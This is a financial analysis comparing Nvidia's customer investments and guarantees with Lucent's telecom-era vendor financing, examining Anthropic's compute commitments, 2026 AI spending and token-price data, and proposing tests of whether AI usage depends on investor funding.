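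UBS estimated that the original OpenAI deal could provide up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue. Goldman Sachs put circular deals at less than 15% of Nvidia's 2027 revenue. Newer accounts allow three other calculations, each measuring something different.

| Measure | Share of Nvidia's revenue | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UBS | Up to 13%, for 2026 | Sales linked to the OpenAI deal |
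| Goldman Sachs | Under 15%, for 2027 | Sales linked to circular deals |
| Nvidia's purchases of shares | 24%, February to July 2026 | All shares Nvidia bought, in customers or not |
| OpenAI's investor-funded spending | 9%, third quarter of 2026 | Investors' money, if all of it had reached Nvidia |
| OpenAI's planned purchases | About 19%, next financial year | Future orders, whoever pays for them |

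Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the six months, equal to 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue. A year earlier, it bought $1.2 billion, or just over 1% of revenue. Nvidia's own money would account for 24% of its revenue only if every company immediately spent all of the investment on Nvidia's products. Some may buy nothing from Nvidia, and AI labs also have salaries to pay.

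However, the sales that Nvidia's investments make possible could exceed 24%. A young cloud company that receives $10 million from Nvidia might use it to borrow $40 million and buy $50 million of chips. Nvidia's own money pays for only a fifth of that sale, but the company might not have got the loan without Nvidia's backing.

OpenAI spent $10.9 billion of investors' money in the third quarter. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its own quarter, which ended in late October. Some of OpenAI's money went to staff and some stayed with the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI, so it paid for less than 9% of Nvidia's revenue. This figure excludes other labs, including SpaceX's AI division.

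The low figure is reassuring only about payments made so far. Cloud companies buy chips first and collect rent from labs over several years. If Microsoft spends $5 billion of its profits on chips for OpenAI, none of Nvidia's revenue from the sale is investor money. But Microsoft will recover the $5 billion only if OpenAI can later pay its rent with money from customers or new investors.

OpenAI's planned purchases are a better guide to that dependence. Nvidia describes a sales opportunity of roughly $600 billion through 2030 if it extends its support to the rest of the Ohio campus. Spread evenly, this is about $135 billion a year. Nvidia is on course for about $424 billion of revenue in its current financial year and has forecast 70% growth for the next (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). That growth would bring its revenue to about $720 billion, and OpenAI's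 average annual purchases would equal 19% of that. Those purchases would also be more than three times OpenAI's latest annualised revenue, although OpenAI would rent much of the equipment and pay for it gradually.

Nvidia does not report how much of its revenue comes from companies it has invested in. It splits data-centre sales between the largest cloud and internet companies, which bought $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, and all other customers, which bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). The second group includes both young, indebted cloud companies and banks and carmakers. In the previous quarter, Nvidia moved one company from the second group to the first because its business had changed, and adjusted the older figures to match. The split is therefore an unreliable measure of investor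 funding, as a list of venture-backed customers would have been when SpaceX bought Cursor.

Three customers each provided 13–16% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of the financial year. Knowing the names of its direct buyers wouldn't show how much revenue comes from the AI labs' investor money either, because those buyers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies.

### Compared with the telecom loans

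Lucent mostly lent its customers money, while Nvidia mostly buys shares in them. A customer that can't repay a loan defaults, as Winstar did, but a company never has to repay its shareholders. Shares are therefore safer for the customer but riskier for the supplier, because shareholders are paid after all creditors if the customer fails. Shares can also rise in value, whereas Lucent could earn only interest on its loans. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in six months, a sixth of its profit before tax. If AI companies' valuations fell, Nvidia could lose both sales and investment gains.

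The Ohio deal brings Nvidia's guarantees for customers' data centres to as much as $108.5 billion, or 26% of the year's expected revenue. That moves it closer to Lucent, whose promises of loans and guarantees were 28% of revenue in 2000. The two ratios are not fully comparable, because Lucent's customers could draw their loans straight away, while Nvidia would pay only after a default, and its exposure to each building shrinks over the 20-year lease.

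Another Nvidia arrangement is more like Lucent's loans. Nvidia has promised to pay up to $36 billion to rent computing from cloud companies that buy its chips. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of chips, and Nvidia agrees to rent $200 million of computing a year if nobody else does. If other customers rent it all, Nvidia pays nothing and may take a share of the income. If none appear, Nvidia pays to use chips that it has already counted as sold. The cloud company can withdraw the capacity and sell it to someone else at a better price, so Nvidia would pay the most when demand was weakest.

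The two companies differ most clearly in cash flow. Lucent's operations used up $0.7 billion in its 2000 financial year. Nvidia's brought in $74.4 billion in six months, $32 billion more than it spent on shares in other companies. At that rate, Nvidia could pay the whole Ohio guarantee in under nine months, though its sales would probably be falling if it had to.

Nvidia also collects its bills faster than Lucent did, waiting about 60 days for payment in July, compared with Lucent's 114 days in 2000. But the amount customers owed Nvidia had risen 64% in six months, to $63.1 billion, somewhat faster than sales. Longer payment terms may explain part of the rise, since Nvidia gives some financially strong customers 90 days to a year to pay.

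The carriers' new fibre often lay unused, whereas AI chips have been scarce. Nvidia (2025) said that cloud companies had sold out of them in November 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic paid much higher prices to get $5.0 billion of computing at short notice. Nvidia's statement is weak evidence of demand because it sells the chips, but Anthropic's willingness to pay extra is strong evidence. Neither shows that capacity will still be scarce in 2028, when the Ohio campus opens, or that revenue from the tokens sold from it will cover the rent.

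Nvidia is bringing in outside lenders from the start, whereas Lucent lent to its customers and then tried to sell the debt. Hong reports that in August 2026 Nvidia joined six financial institutions in a plan to raise more than $500 billion for computing. The month before, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had concluded that firms packaging certain data-centre debt need not keep part of the risk. Using outside lenders protects Nvidia from bad loans, but spreads the losses more widely if AI customers can't pay.

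### Nvidia's reply and the critics' answer

In its own account of the Ohio deal, Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." It argues that it is only securing sites in advance, as it does with memory chips, and that another tenant could take over if OpenAI left. It adds that most of its customers are rich enough to arrange their own buildings. Nvidia also has more customers to rely on than before. In August, Nvidia (2026) said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that several labs now were.

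Critics can accept that OpenAI will pay but still ask where it will get the money, since investors cover half of its spending. Nvidia says labs need help because many are growing faster than their finances can support, which was also true of the new telephone carriers. If OpenAI failed because people were buying less AI, another tenant would be hard to find, since other labs would also have spare space.

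Nvidia has the stronger argument about past sales. Its customers were mostly rich companies that paid cash, and its own investments before 2026 were too small to explain its growth. The critics have a stronger case about sales from 2028 on, which will depend more on labs that can't yet support their own leases.

### Anthropic's promises and its suppliers' revenue

Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November 2026, listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, up from $895.4 billion a week earlier. The first version showed plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some contracts run until 2045.

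Not all of this is certain revenue for suppliers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of that total depended on conditions or could be terminated, which leaves about $682 billion. Sean adds that the three big cloud companies receive their minimum payments only as they deliver capacity, so they have to at least start building the data centres before they are paid.

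EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of the commitments to fall due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the smaller, the remaining $381 billion falls due over the following three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic spent 57 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. To keep that ratio while spending $117 billion a year, it would need about $206 billion of annual revenue, three times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

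That isn't absurd for a company whose revenue had grown thirteenfold in a year. But if sales stayed at the $80 billion a year that Sacra estimated for October, Anthropic would need at least $37 billion a year from other sources, not counting staff pay. Most of that would come from investors, so suppliers that received hardly any investor money from Anthropic in 2026 could then receive a great deal under the same contracts.

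If investors refused to provide more money, suppliers would have a legal claim on Anthropic under their contracts but might not be paid, as Lucent found when Winstar went bankrupt. An AI supplier would at least keep its data centres and could rent them to others, probably for less.

Suppliers have made long-term commitments of their own based on such orders. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia can cancel or adjust some of these before it places firm orders, but they total more than three times its guarantees. Like Exodus, it could be hurt even if growth only slowed.

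## What did customers do when prices and budgets changed?

Anthropic can meet its commitments out of sales only if its customers keep buying, and figures from a boom can't show whether they would in worse times. Two recent episodes offer some evidence. Startup funding fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, and in the second half of 2026 token prices fell steeply while many companies began to limit their AI budgets.

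### Cloud sales in the 2022–2023 downturn

US venture investment fell from about $345 billion in 2021 to about $170 billion in 2023, according to PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association. Over the same period, growth slowed at the cloud companies that startups use to run their products. Annual growth in Amazon's cloud sales fell from 37% at the start of 2022 to 12% in mid-2023. Growth at Microsoft's Azure slowed from 46% to 26%, and at Google's cloud from 44% to 22%.

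None of the three lost revenue over a full year. Amazon's cloud sales rose from $80 billion in 2022 to $91 billion in 2023. If they had grown again at their 2022 rate of 29%, they would have reached about $103 billion. The $12 billion difference includes savings by customers of every kind and the slower growth expected of a larger business, so startups' cuts probably cost Amazon much less. Amazon said at the time that businesses of all sizes were trying to lower their cloud bills. It didn't report sales to startups separately.

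By early 2024 Amazon's cloud growth had recovered to 17%, although venture investment was still far below its 2021 level. Demand for AI explains part of the recovery. Many startups had also raised enough money in 2021 to last two years or more, which delayed the effect of the downturn, as savings did for Yahoo's advertisers in 2000.

The episode is only partly reassuring for AI labs. Startups were a modest part of the cloud companies' business, whereas Apollo finds that four-fifths of the heaviest AI spenders on Ramp are venture-backed. AI customers can also often switch a product to a cheaper model by changing a few settings, while moving a product between clouds can take months of engineering.

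### Ramp's figures for 2026

Ramp's payment records show that AI spending by American businesses grew quickly until July 2026 and has hardly grown since. The table combines several of Ramp's monthly updates. The per-employee figures are medians within each group, and the August figure for the top 1% is calculated from September's.

| Month | Total spending, change from month before | Top 1%, per employee per month | Top 10%, per employee per month |
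| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | growing | $9,873 | – |
| August | almost none | about $8,570 | $740 |
| September | almost none | $9,568 | $813 |
| October | +1.65% | $10,200 | $801 |
| November | +0.6% | lower | lower |

The per-employee figures up to September come from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The figures for the newest month come from Kharazian's *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026). Kharazian thinks companies cut back on subscriptions and rented chips in November, possibly because of Thanksgiving.

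Ramp revises these numbers heavily. By November it had raised its July figure for the top 1% by a third. It first reported a 9.7% fall in August, but the later figures show a 13% fall. A single month's change in such a small group is weak evidence, and by October the group was spending more than it had in July.

A summer dip is plausible because people still start most AI work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Sunday accounted for 6.3% of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025. Software that ran day and night would use a seventh of its tokens, or 14%, on Sundays. When engineers go on holiday in August, much of their AI use probably stops.

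Total spending barely grew in October, and holidays can't explain why. Engineering teams, the largest buyers, were spending less than at their summer peak. Customer-service teams offset part of that drop. Their share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects them to choose cheaper, faster models.

### Less money per token, more tokens

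Spending is price times quantity, so it can stay flat even when both change a lot. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. A company that spends $11,500 a month could buy 10 billion tokens at the March price and 16.9 billion at the September price, or 69% more. The lab would receive the same revenue from this company but have to process far more text.

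Other price indexes also fell. Silicon Data's dropped from $2.07 in late May to less than $1 in October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). The data company Ornn's index of what Anthropic's customers pay fell from more than $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83, according to 许. Price levels differ between indexes, since Ramp's average for Anthropic was already near 90 cents in June.

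Some of the fall came from price cuts. In late July OpenAI lowered the prices of two of its cheaper models by up to 80%, three days after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model that anyone could download. Anthropic announced price cuts in August.

The average price can also fall when no seller changes a price. 龙 (2026), in *华尔街激辩“Token经济学*, gives an example. An advanced model costs $10 per million tokens and a simple one costs $1. In the first month, customers buy 100 units, all from the advanced model, at an average price of $10. The next month, they buy the same 100 units plus 100 from the simple model, and the average drops to $5.50. Demand has doubled and spending has risen by 10%, but someone who saw only the price index might think the market was collapsing.

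Long agent sessions have a similar effect. An agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and labs charge far less for text stored from an earlier step. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, told Phillips that this was helping to lower the average.

### How sensitive are buyers to price?

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For large changes, it is better to use logarithms:

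ε = −ln(Q₂/Q₁) ÷ ln(P₂/P₁)

where P is the price, Q is the quantity, and 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later dates. If ε is 1, a price cut leaves spending unchanged. Above 1, a price cut raises spending, and below 1, it lowers spending.

If spending had been flat from March to September, the price elasticity of demand would be 1. But spending grew until July, so the estimate depends on the period chosen. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) gives much higher estimates of 4.3 for businesses on Ramp and 6.8 for OpenRouter. Both are consistent with a price fall of about 43%, but Tunguz's figures for tokens and spending imply that buyers paid about 58% less per token. With that larger fall, the same data give elasticities of 2.8 and 4.5.

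| Data | Change in price | Change in tokens | Apparent elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp, March to September, if spending had been flat | −41% | +69% | 1.0 |
| Ramp, October | −21% | about +29% | 1.1 |
| Ramp, Tunguz's comparison | −58% | 11.1 times | 2.8 |
| OpenRouter, Tunguz's comparison | −58% | 50 times | 4.5 |

None of these numbers is a reliable estimate, because prices weren't the only thing that changed. Models improved, more companies began using them, and programmers gave them longer tasks. If these changes alone would have raised token use by 30% between March and September, lower prices would explain only the remaining increase, from 130 tokens to 169 for every 100 at the start. That is another 30%, which gives an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1. At 0.5, the price cuts alone would have lowered the labs' revenue.

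The average price also depends partly on which models customers choose. In 龙's example, the formula gives an elasticity of about 1.2 even though neither model's price changed. Labs may also cut prices because demand is weakening or a rival is gaining on them, in which case the price cut is a response to customers' behaviour rather than its cause.

Tunguz notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% when, in November 2025, it released Claude Opus 4.5, which lowered the cost of a task. But the new model was also better, so some customers would have bought more even at the old price.

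### Is demand large only when computing is nearly free?

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, draws the most pessimistic conclusion from the slowdown. In Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, he suggests that demand for computing may exist "only when compute is effectively free". *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) reports that he describes the demand curve as flat and very sensitive to price. He also argues that "the marginal cost of producing compute exceeds the marginal benefit it delivers".

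If buyers were as sensitive to price as Slok says, the summer's price cuts should have raised spending sharply, but they didn't. An elasticity near 1 suggests that demand is less sensitive than he says, which is bad news for labs that hope to make up for lower prices with volume.

High price sensitivity would matter most if labs had to raise prices, for instance because investors stopped covering their losses. With an elasticity of 3, a 20% price rise would cut token use by 42% and revenue by 31%. With an elasticity of 1, token use would fall by 17% and revenue would stay the same. Prices fell for most of 2026, so the year's data provide little evidence of how customers would react to an increase.

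The heaviest users also pay too much for their usage to be called "effectively free". The median company in Ramp's top 1% spends about as much per employee as a second salary, and Anthropic's customers as a group paid the company more than it spent on the computing they used.

Slok's claim that few companies can yet point to higher profits from AI is better supported. He finds no improvement in profit margins or revenue per worker among large American companies outside the biggest technology firms. But these measures are not sensitive enough to show small gains, and most companies still spend little on AI. The median business on Ramp paid $16.32 per employee in October, or about $200 a year, and even a tenfold return on that would be hard to see in a large company's accounts.

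According to 许, a September Goldman Sachs report found that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December, while demand for the most advanced models, on which labs earn the highest margins, had grown half as fast. That would still be roughly a ninefold increase. Even if the price of those models had halved, spending on them would have more than quadrupled. Goldman's data came partly from OpenRouter, a service for comparing models, whose users are probably quicker than most developers to switch to cheaper ones.

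Ramp's records show some of the same caution about expensive models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its most expensive model at the time, it made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought in the first month. Ramp concluded from this that there was an upper limit on what businesses would pay. The share of all tokens going to the most advanced models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by September, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

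By December, however, Kharazian was arguing that price cuts explained the weak spending better than a move to simpler models. A business that has just started to spend on AI puts about 25% of that spending into the most advanced models, but after 21 months the share is 64%. The two findings are compatible because advanced models cost so much more per token that companies can send routine work to cheap models and still spend most of their money on hard tasks.

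More efficient models can also lower customers' bills for the same work. SaaStr reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer with a fixed amount of work would pay up to 40% less while valuing AI just as much as before. Kharazian (2026) writes in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that models designed to do particular business tasks with few tokens are also lowering spending.

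Tunguz reports that rents for AI chips at specialised cloud companies rose by 48% over the year, while tokens got cheaper. The higher rents don't suggest weak demand for computing, so token prices fell more because of efficiency and competition between labs than because of a surplus of idle chips.

In June, analysts at JPMorgan called companies' efforts to trim their bills a small speed bump on the way to higher spending, and expected token spending to be clearly higher a year later. Ramp's figures since August don't support that forecast so far, though half a year remains. Kharazian's data suggest that spending will grow, but more slowly. A typical business increases its AI spending by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year and by 6.8% a month after eighteen months. Even the lower rate would more than double spending in a year. But these rates are for a typical business, and total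 spending could stay flat if the few biggest spenders cut back.

### Anthropic's third quarter

The slowdown wasn't confined to Ramp's customers. It also appears in Anthropic's accounts, which include the large companies that Ramp misses. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.84 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.40 billion in the third. Its annual rate of revenue climbed from $47 billion to $65 billion in the roughly two months to the end of July. From the $65 billion rate that Anthropic reported then, SaaStr infers that revenue grew by only about 3–4% a month in August and September.

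Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by roughly $600 million between the two quarters. Without that loss, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, still far less than the second quarter's 144%. The percentages make the slowdown look worse than it was, though, because each is calculated from a larger base than the one before.

Price explains more of the slowdown when it is measured in dollars. The third quarter's increase was $1.44 billion smaller than the second's, and the price cuts account for $600 million of that, or about two-fifths. SaaStr doubts that holidays explain the rest. AI use fell by about 20% for two weeks at Christmas, and a similar dip in summer would reduce the quarter's revenue by about 3%, or $500 million. Together with the price cuts, that would leave about $300 million unexplained.

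The calculation treats lost revenue from lower prices as a pure loss. If lower prices also led customers to buy more, the net cost of the cuts was less than $600 million, and something else must explain more of the slowdown.

The evidence for October conflicts. Ramp recorded only a 0.5% rise in spending on Anthropic's tokens that month. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, which would require growth of about 15% in the month if the August and September figures are right. Either Sacra's estimate is too high, or most of the growth came from customers whose payments Ramp doesn't see, such as those who buy Claude through Amazon or Google.

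### Who cut back first?

Complaints about cost became common in the late spring of 2026. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". An unnamed AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

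Earlier that spring, some employers had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, known as "tokenmaxxing", and ranked staff on leaderboards. Amazon and Meta shut down their leaderboards in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. All three could easily afford the tokens but had other reasons to cut back. Leaderboards encourage waste, and Microsoft sells a coding assistant that competes with Claude Code.

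Rich, established companies were the first to limit AI use publicly. The heaviest spenders on Ramp, most of them venture-backed, kept increasing their spending until July. If a shortage of investors' money had started the slowdown, one would expect venture-backed companies to have cut back first.

But the two kinds of evidence aren't directly comparable. Closing a leaderboard doesn't show that Amazon or Meta spent less afterwards, and Ramp doesn't publish monthly spending for venture-backed and other companies separately. Some startups may have cut their bills in May while others increased theirs by more. Spending by the top 1% fell in August, while spending by the top 10% rose in September, so the group with the most startups had the sharpest swings in both directions.

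The slowdown also doesn't show what these startups would do without new funding, because customers in 2026 were reacting to prices, holidays and their own budget rules. A startup that switches to a cheaper model still has its investors' money and can spend the savings on more tokens, but one that can't raise its next round may have to stop buying them.

### How easily customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave at short notice, so little of its future revenue is guaranteed. At the end of June 2026, customers had signed contracts to pay about $10.8 billion, according to Kahn. Anthropic had taken in more than that in the previous three months.

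Kharazian told Phillips that AI spending is "not particularly sticky", and that billions of dollars can shift between providers when a new model comes out. In November, businesses on Ramp spent 6.2% less on OpenAI and 5.5% more on Anthropic. The share of businesses paying SpaceX's AI division rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

Switching between labs is a much smaller problem for the industry than for any one lab, because the money still goes to AI. But it does put pressure on prices, since a lab that charges too much can lose a customer within weeks. Only about 1% of business spending on Ramp goes to open models, not counting companies that run them on their own computers. Kharazian still thinks these models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, much as budget airlines hold down other airlines' fares.

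When weak contracts let customers leave at any time, their continued spending is also better evidence that they think AI is worth the price. A customer in the second year of a fixed contract may keep paying only because it has to.

Anthropic has been trying to get firmer commitments from large customers by offering them cheaper tokens if they sign contracts for several years with a minimum payment they can't cancel. Suppose a customer that uses $10 million of tokens a year at list price gets a 20% discount for promising to pay at least $8 million a year. If it later halves its use, its tokens cost only $4 million at the discounted price, but it still owes $8 million. Anthropic accepts less revenue while demand is strong so that it loses less if customers cut back.

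A contractual minimum protects Anthropic less when the customer is a startup that depends on its next funding round. A bank will almost certainly pay the minimum. A startup that runs out of cash would still owe it, but Anthropic would have to claim the money in bankruptcy, as Lucent did with Winstar.

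## Which evidence would separate subsidised from sustained usage?

The startups that trimmed their AI bills in 2026 still had their investors' money, so their cuts don't show how much usage would continue without it. Measuring that requires observing buyers when they gain or lose funding, or when they pay a price that covers the full cost. The table lists six ways to do this, starting with the most informative.

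| Test | Result that suggests sustained usage | Result that suggests dependence on investors | Who has the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab revenue by customers' funding and profits | Most revenue comes from consumers and profitable companies | Much of it comes from startups whose sales can't cover their bills | Labs, with help from funding databases |
| AI spending before and after a funding round | Bills grow no faster than at similar startups | Bills jump when the money arrives | Payment companies such as Ramp and Mercury |
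| Spending by startups whose funding ran out | They keep buying AI out of sales | They stop buying when the cash is gone | Payment companies, accountants |
| Retention after a price rise to full cost | Most usage continues | Customers leave or use much less | Labs, application companies |
| AI bill as a share of the buyer's gross profit | A small share | Close to 100%, or above it | Buyers, their accountants |
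| Savings or extra sales at the final user | Larger than the full-cost price | Smaller than the full-cost price | Employers |

### How each test can mislead

A lab could estimate how much of its revenue depends on investors by sorting that revenue by customer. Suppose it receives $1 billion, with $550 million from consumers and profitable companies, $250 million from loss-making startups that could still pay their AI bills from sales, and $200 million from startups that couldn't. Only the last $200 million clearly depends on investors.

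Sorting customers is manageable because large ones supply most of the revenue. PitchBook counted more than 1,000 companies that paid Anthropic over $1 million a year in June 2026, twice as many as two months earlier. But funding databases record funding rounds more reliably than profits, so the lab would need many customers' financial accounts. It may also know little about companies that buy through Amazon or Google. A takeover can suddenly move a customer from one group to another, as it did with Cursor.

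Startups that run out of money offer the closest test of critics' fear that AI usage will fall when investor funding ends. But they often run out because the business is failing, in which case usage may fall because they have fewer customers to serve. Comparing cuts in AI spending with cuts in other costs helps show how much a startup values AI. If it reduces its monthly spending from $500,000 to $200,000 but its AI bill only from $50,000 to $40,000, its managers evidently value AI more than most of what they dropped. Even then, the usage is sustained only if sales cover the remaining $200,000.

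Payments to one lab may also fall because a customer has switched to another. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

A price rise shows whether customers will pay the full cost of a service. Suppose a subscription sells for $20 a month and costs $28 to serve. The lab raises the price to $30, and 700 of 1,000 subscribers stay. It used to lose $8,000 a month on the group and now makes $1,400, provided that the average cost per subscriber hasn't risen because mostly light users left. This is a good test of whether usage depends on below-cost pricing, but a poor test of whether it depends on venture funding, because a startup that has just raised $20 million will hardly notice another $10 per seat. Measuring dependence on venture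 funding requires a separate count of customers who pay from their own earnings.

Long contracts can delay customers' response to a price rise, but little of Anthropic's future revenue is under contract. Anthropic may already have some of the evidence, since it could see how many people kept running OpenClaw after they had to pay by the token. Those who stopped were refusing the list price, which may be well above cost, so some of them might still have paid a price that only covered cost.

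One test of whether an application company depends on investor funding is to compare its AI bill with its gross profit before AI, meaning sales minus all other direct costs. A company with $10 million of sales and $2 million of other direct costs has $8 million of gross profit before AI. A $2 million AI bill takes 25% of that. A $9 million bill takes 113%, so the company couldn't cover it from sales even before paying its staff. A share above 100% is strong evidence of dependence on investor funding. A low share is weaker evidence of sustained usage, because the company may need expensive advertising to keep its customers, or may sell mainly to other startups.

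Accountants can see both a startup's AI bill and its sales. In 2023 The Information reported that Kruze Consulting, which advises startups on finance, had analysed spending at more than 800 venture-backed companies. They paid OpenAI an average of $2,600 a month, but the median was only $80. The companies had raised an average of $8 million each, so a year at the average bill came to 0.4% of the money raised. With bills that small, it hardly mattered whether investors were funding them. The same records for 2026 would be far more useful, because the heaviest users' bills were much larger that year.

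End users who save money with AI have a reason to keep paying for it, but those savings are hard to measure. Sacra mentions that the accounting firm PwC reportedly cut an underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. The faster process helps an insurer pay for AI only if it brings in more business or takes fewer hours of paid work, and much of the 10 weeks may have been waiting time.

In the Bain survey, 40% of companies reported cost savings below 10%. According to Axios, Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive", but AI can pay for itself with much smaller savings. A company with $100 million of costs and a $500,000 AI bill would break even by saving 0.5%, and a 2% saving would be worth four times the bill. Giving AI to randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams would be more reliable than asking managers. Even then, the savings would only show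 how much a customer could afford to pay, and it might not be willing to pay that much.

### A study of startups around a funding round

Funding rounds make a good experiment because the money arrives on a known date. A study could take startups that closed a first large round in a given month and match each with a startup in the same industry that raised nothing, with similar staff numbers, sales, AI spending and recent growth. It would then compare average monthly AI bills in the six months before and after the round:

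effect = (change at funded startups) − (change at comparison startups)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Average monthly AI bill before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised money | $20,000 | $50,000 | +$30,000 |
| Did not raise | $20,000 | $32,000 | +$12,000 |
| Raised 9–15 months later | $20,000 | $41,000 | +$21,000 |

Bills rose by $30,000 after the funding round, but they also rose by $12,000 over the same months at startups that raised nothing, which leaves $18,000 as the effect of the round. Without this comparison group, one would attribute the whole increase to the round.

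That estimate is probably still too high. Investors choose startups that are growing, and a growing startup would have needed more tokens anyway. Matching on past growth removes only part of this bias, because investors also know things that don't appear in payment records, such as a big contract that is about to start.

A better comparison group is startups that raise a similar round 9 to 15 months later. Investors eventually chose them too, but their money arrives after the study period ends. In the table their bills rose by $21,000, so the estimated effect of the round falls to $9,000, less than a third of the increase among startups that raised first. This doesn't remove the bias completely, since the startups that raised first may have been growing fastest. Researchers can check by comparing the two groups in the year before the earlier round. If the first group's bills were already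 growing faster, the $9,000 is too high as well.

Some startups also start spending when investors promise the money, and press announcements can come months after the money arrives. Bank records show when it arrived. Mercury, whose data Moore and colleagues used to rank AI products, provides banking as well as cards, so it could see both the deposit and many of the payments to AI companies. Ramp has more detailed payment data. *Top SaaS Vendors on Ramp (August 2026)* (Kharazian, 2026) describes a directory of software vendors that Ramp already builds from its customers' transactions. Ramp would need to add the dates of funding rounds.

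A few heavy users could dominate the averages. The 800 startups in Kruze's analysis paid OpenAI about $2.1 million a month, so a single startup with a $500,000 bill would have accounted for nearly a quarter of the total. The study should report medians as well as averages, and show the result without the largest spenders. It should also count startups that shut down as having a bill of zero, because dropping them would make the unfunded group look healthier than it was.

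The result would also help measure the loop between AI revenue and startup funding. An extra $9,000 a month is $108,000 a year, or about 2% of a $5 million round. In the earlier example, startups spent an assumed 20% of new money on AI, which gave a loop gain of 0.4. At 2%, the gain would be 0.04, and the feedback would hardly matter.

The study measures how strongly AI spending responds to new funding, so it could find a small effect even if startups rely on investors to pay for AI. A company with no sales pays its whole bill with investors' money both before and after a round, even if the bill never changes. Losing money may also affect AI spending differently from gaining it, since a startup that runs short may cut its advertising and keep its coding agents. The study therefore needs to be combined with sales figures and with evidence from startups whose money ran out.

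### Why growth, retention and token counts don't settle it

Suppose a lab's only customers are 100 startups, none of which has any sales. Over a year, ten close, and the other 90 raise new rounds and spend four times as much on AI. Meanwhile, the lab halves its price.

| | Start of the year | End of the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 100 | 90 |
| Monthly bill per customer | $10,000 | $40,000 |
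| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Run-rate revenue | $12m | $43.2m |
| Tokens sold per month | 1 trillion | 7.2 trillion |

Run-rate revenue has grown by 260%. Net revenue retention is 360%, because customers who together paid $1 million a month a year ago now pay $3.6 million, even after the closures. Token volume has risen more than sevenfold. But all the revenue came from investors' money, and each startup has six months of cash left. If investors stop funding the startups, all three figures can still look excellent for half a year before revenue falls to zero.

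Real growth figures also cover a short period compared with a funding round, which often lasts about two years. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Many of the customers may have been with Anthropic for much longer, but the lab has to win their spending again with each release. Strong growth in one half-year is therefore weak evidence about what customers would do if investors stopped paying to train new models.

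Retention is hard to interpret even when a lab reports it accurately. In June 2026 PitchBook estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, and the prospectus later gave about 900%. PitchBook's warning about gross reporting still applies. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon in each of two years, and Amazon's cut rises from $10 to $20, retention measured on gross revenue is 100% even though Anthropic's share falls from $90 to $80.

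Investors can also raise retention directly. In its 2025 article on whether AI was a bubble, Ramp gave three reasons why businesses had become less likely to cancel AI products: the products had improved, they fit companies' needs better, and investors, executives and advisers expected companies to invest in AI. A startup that renews a subscription to satisfy its investors counts as retained, but it may cancel when the investors change their minds or stop funding it.

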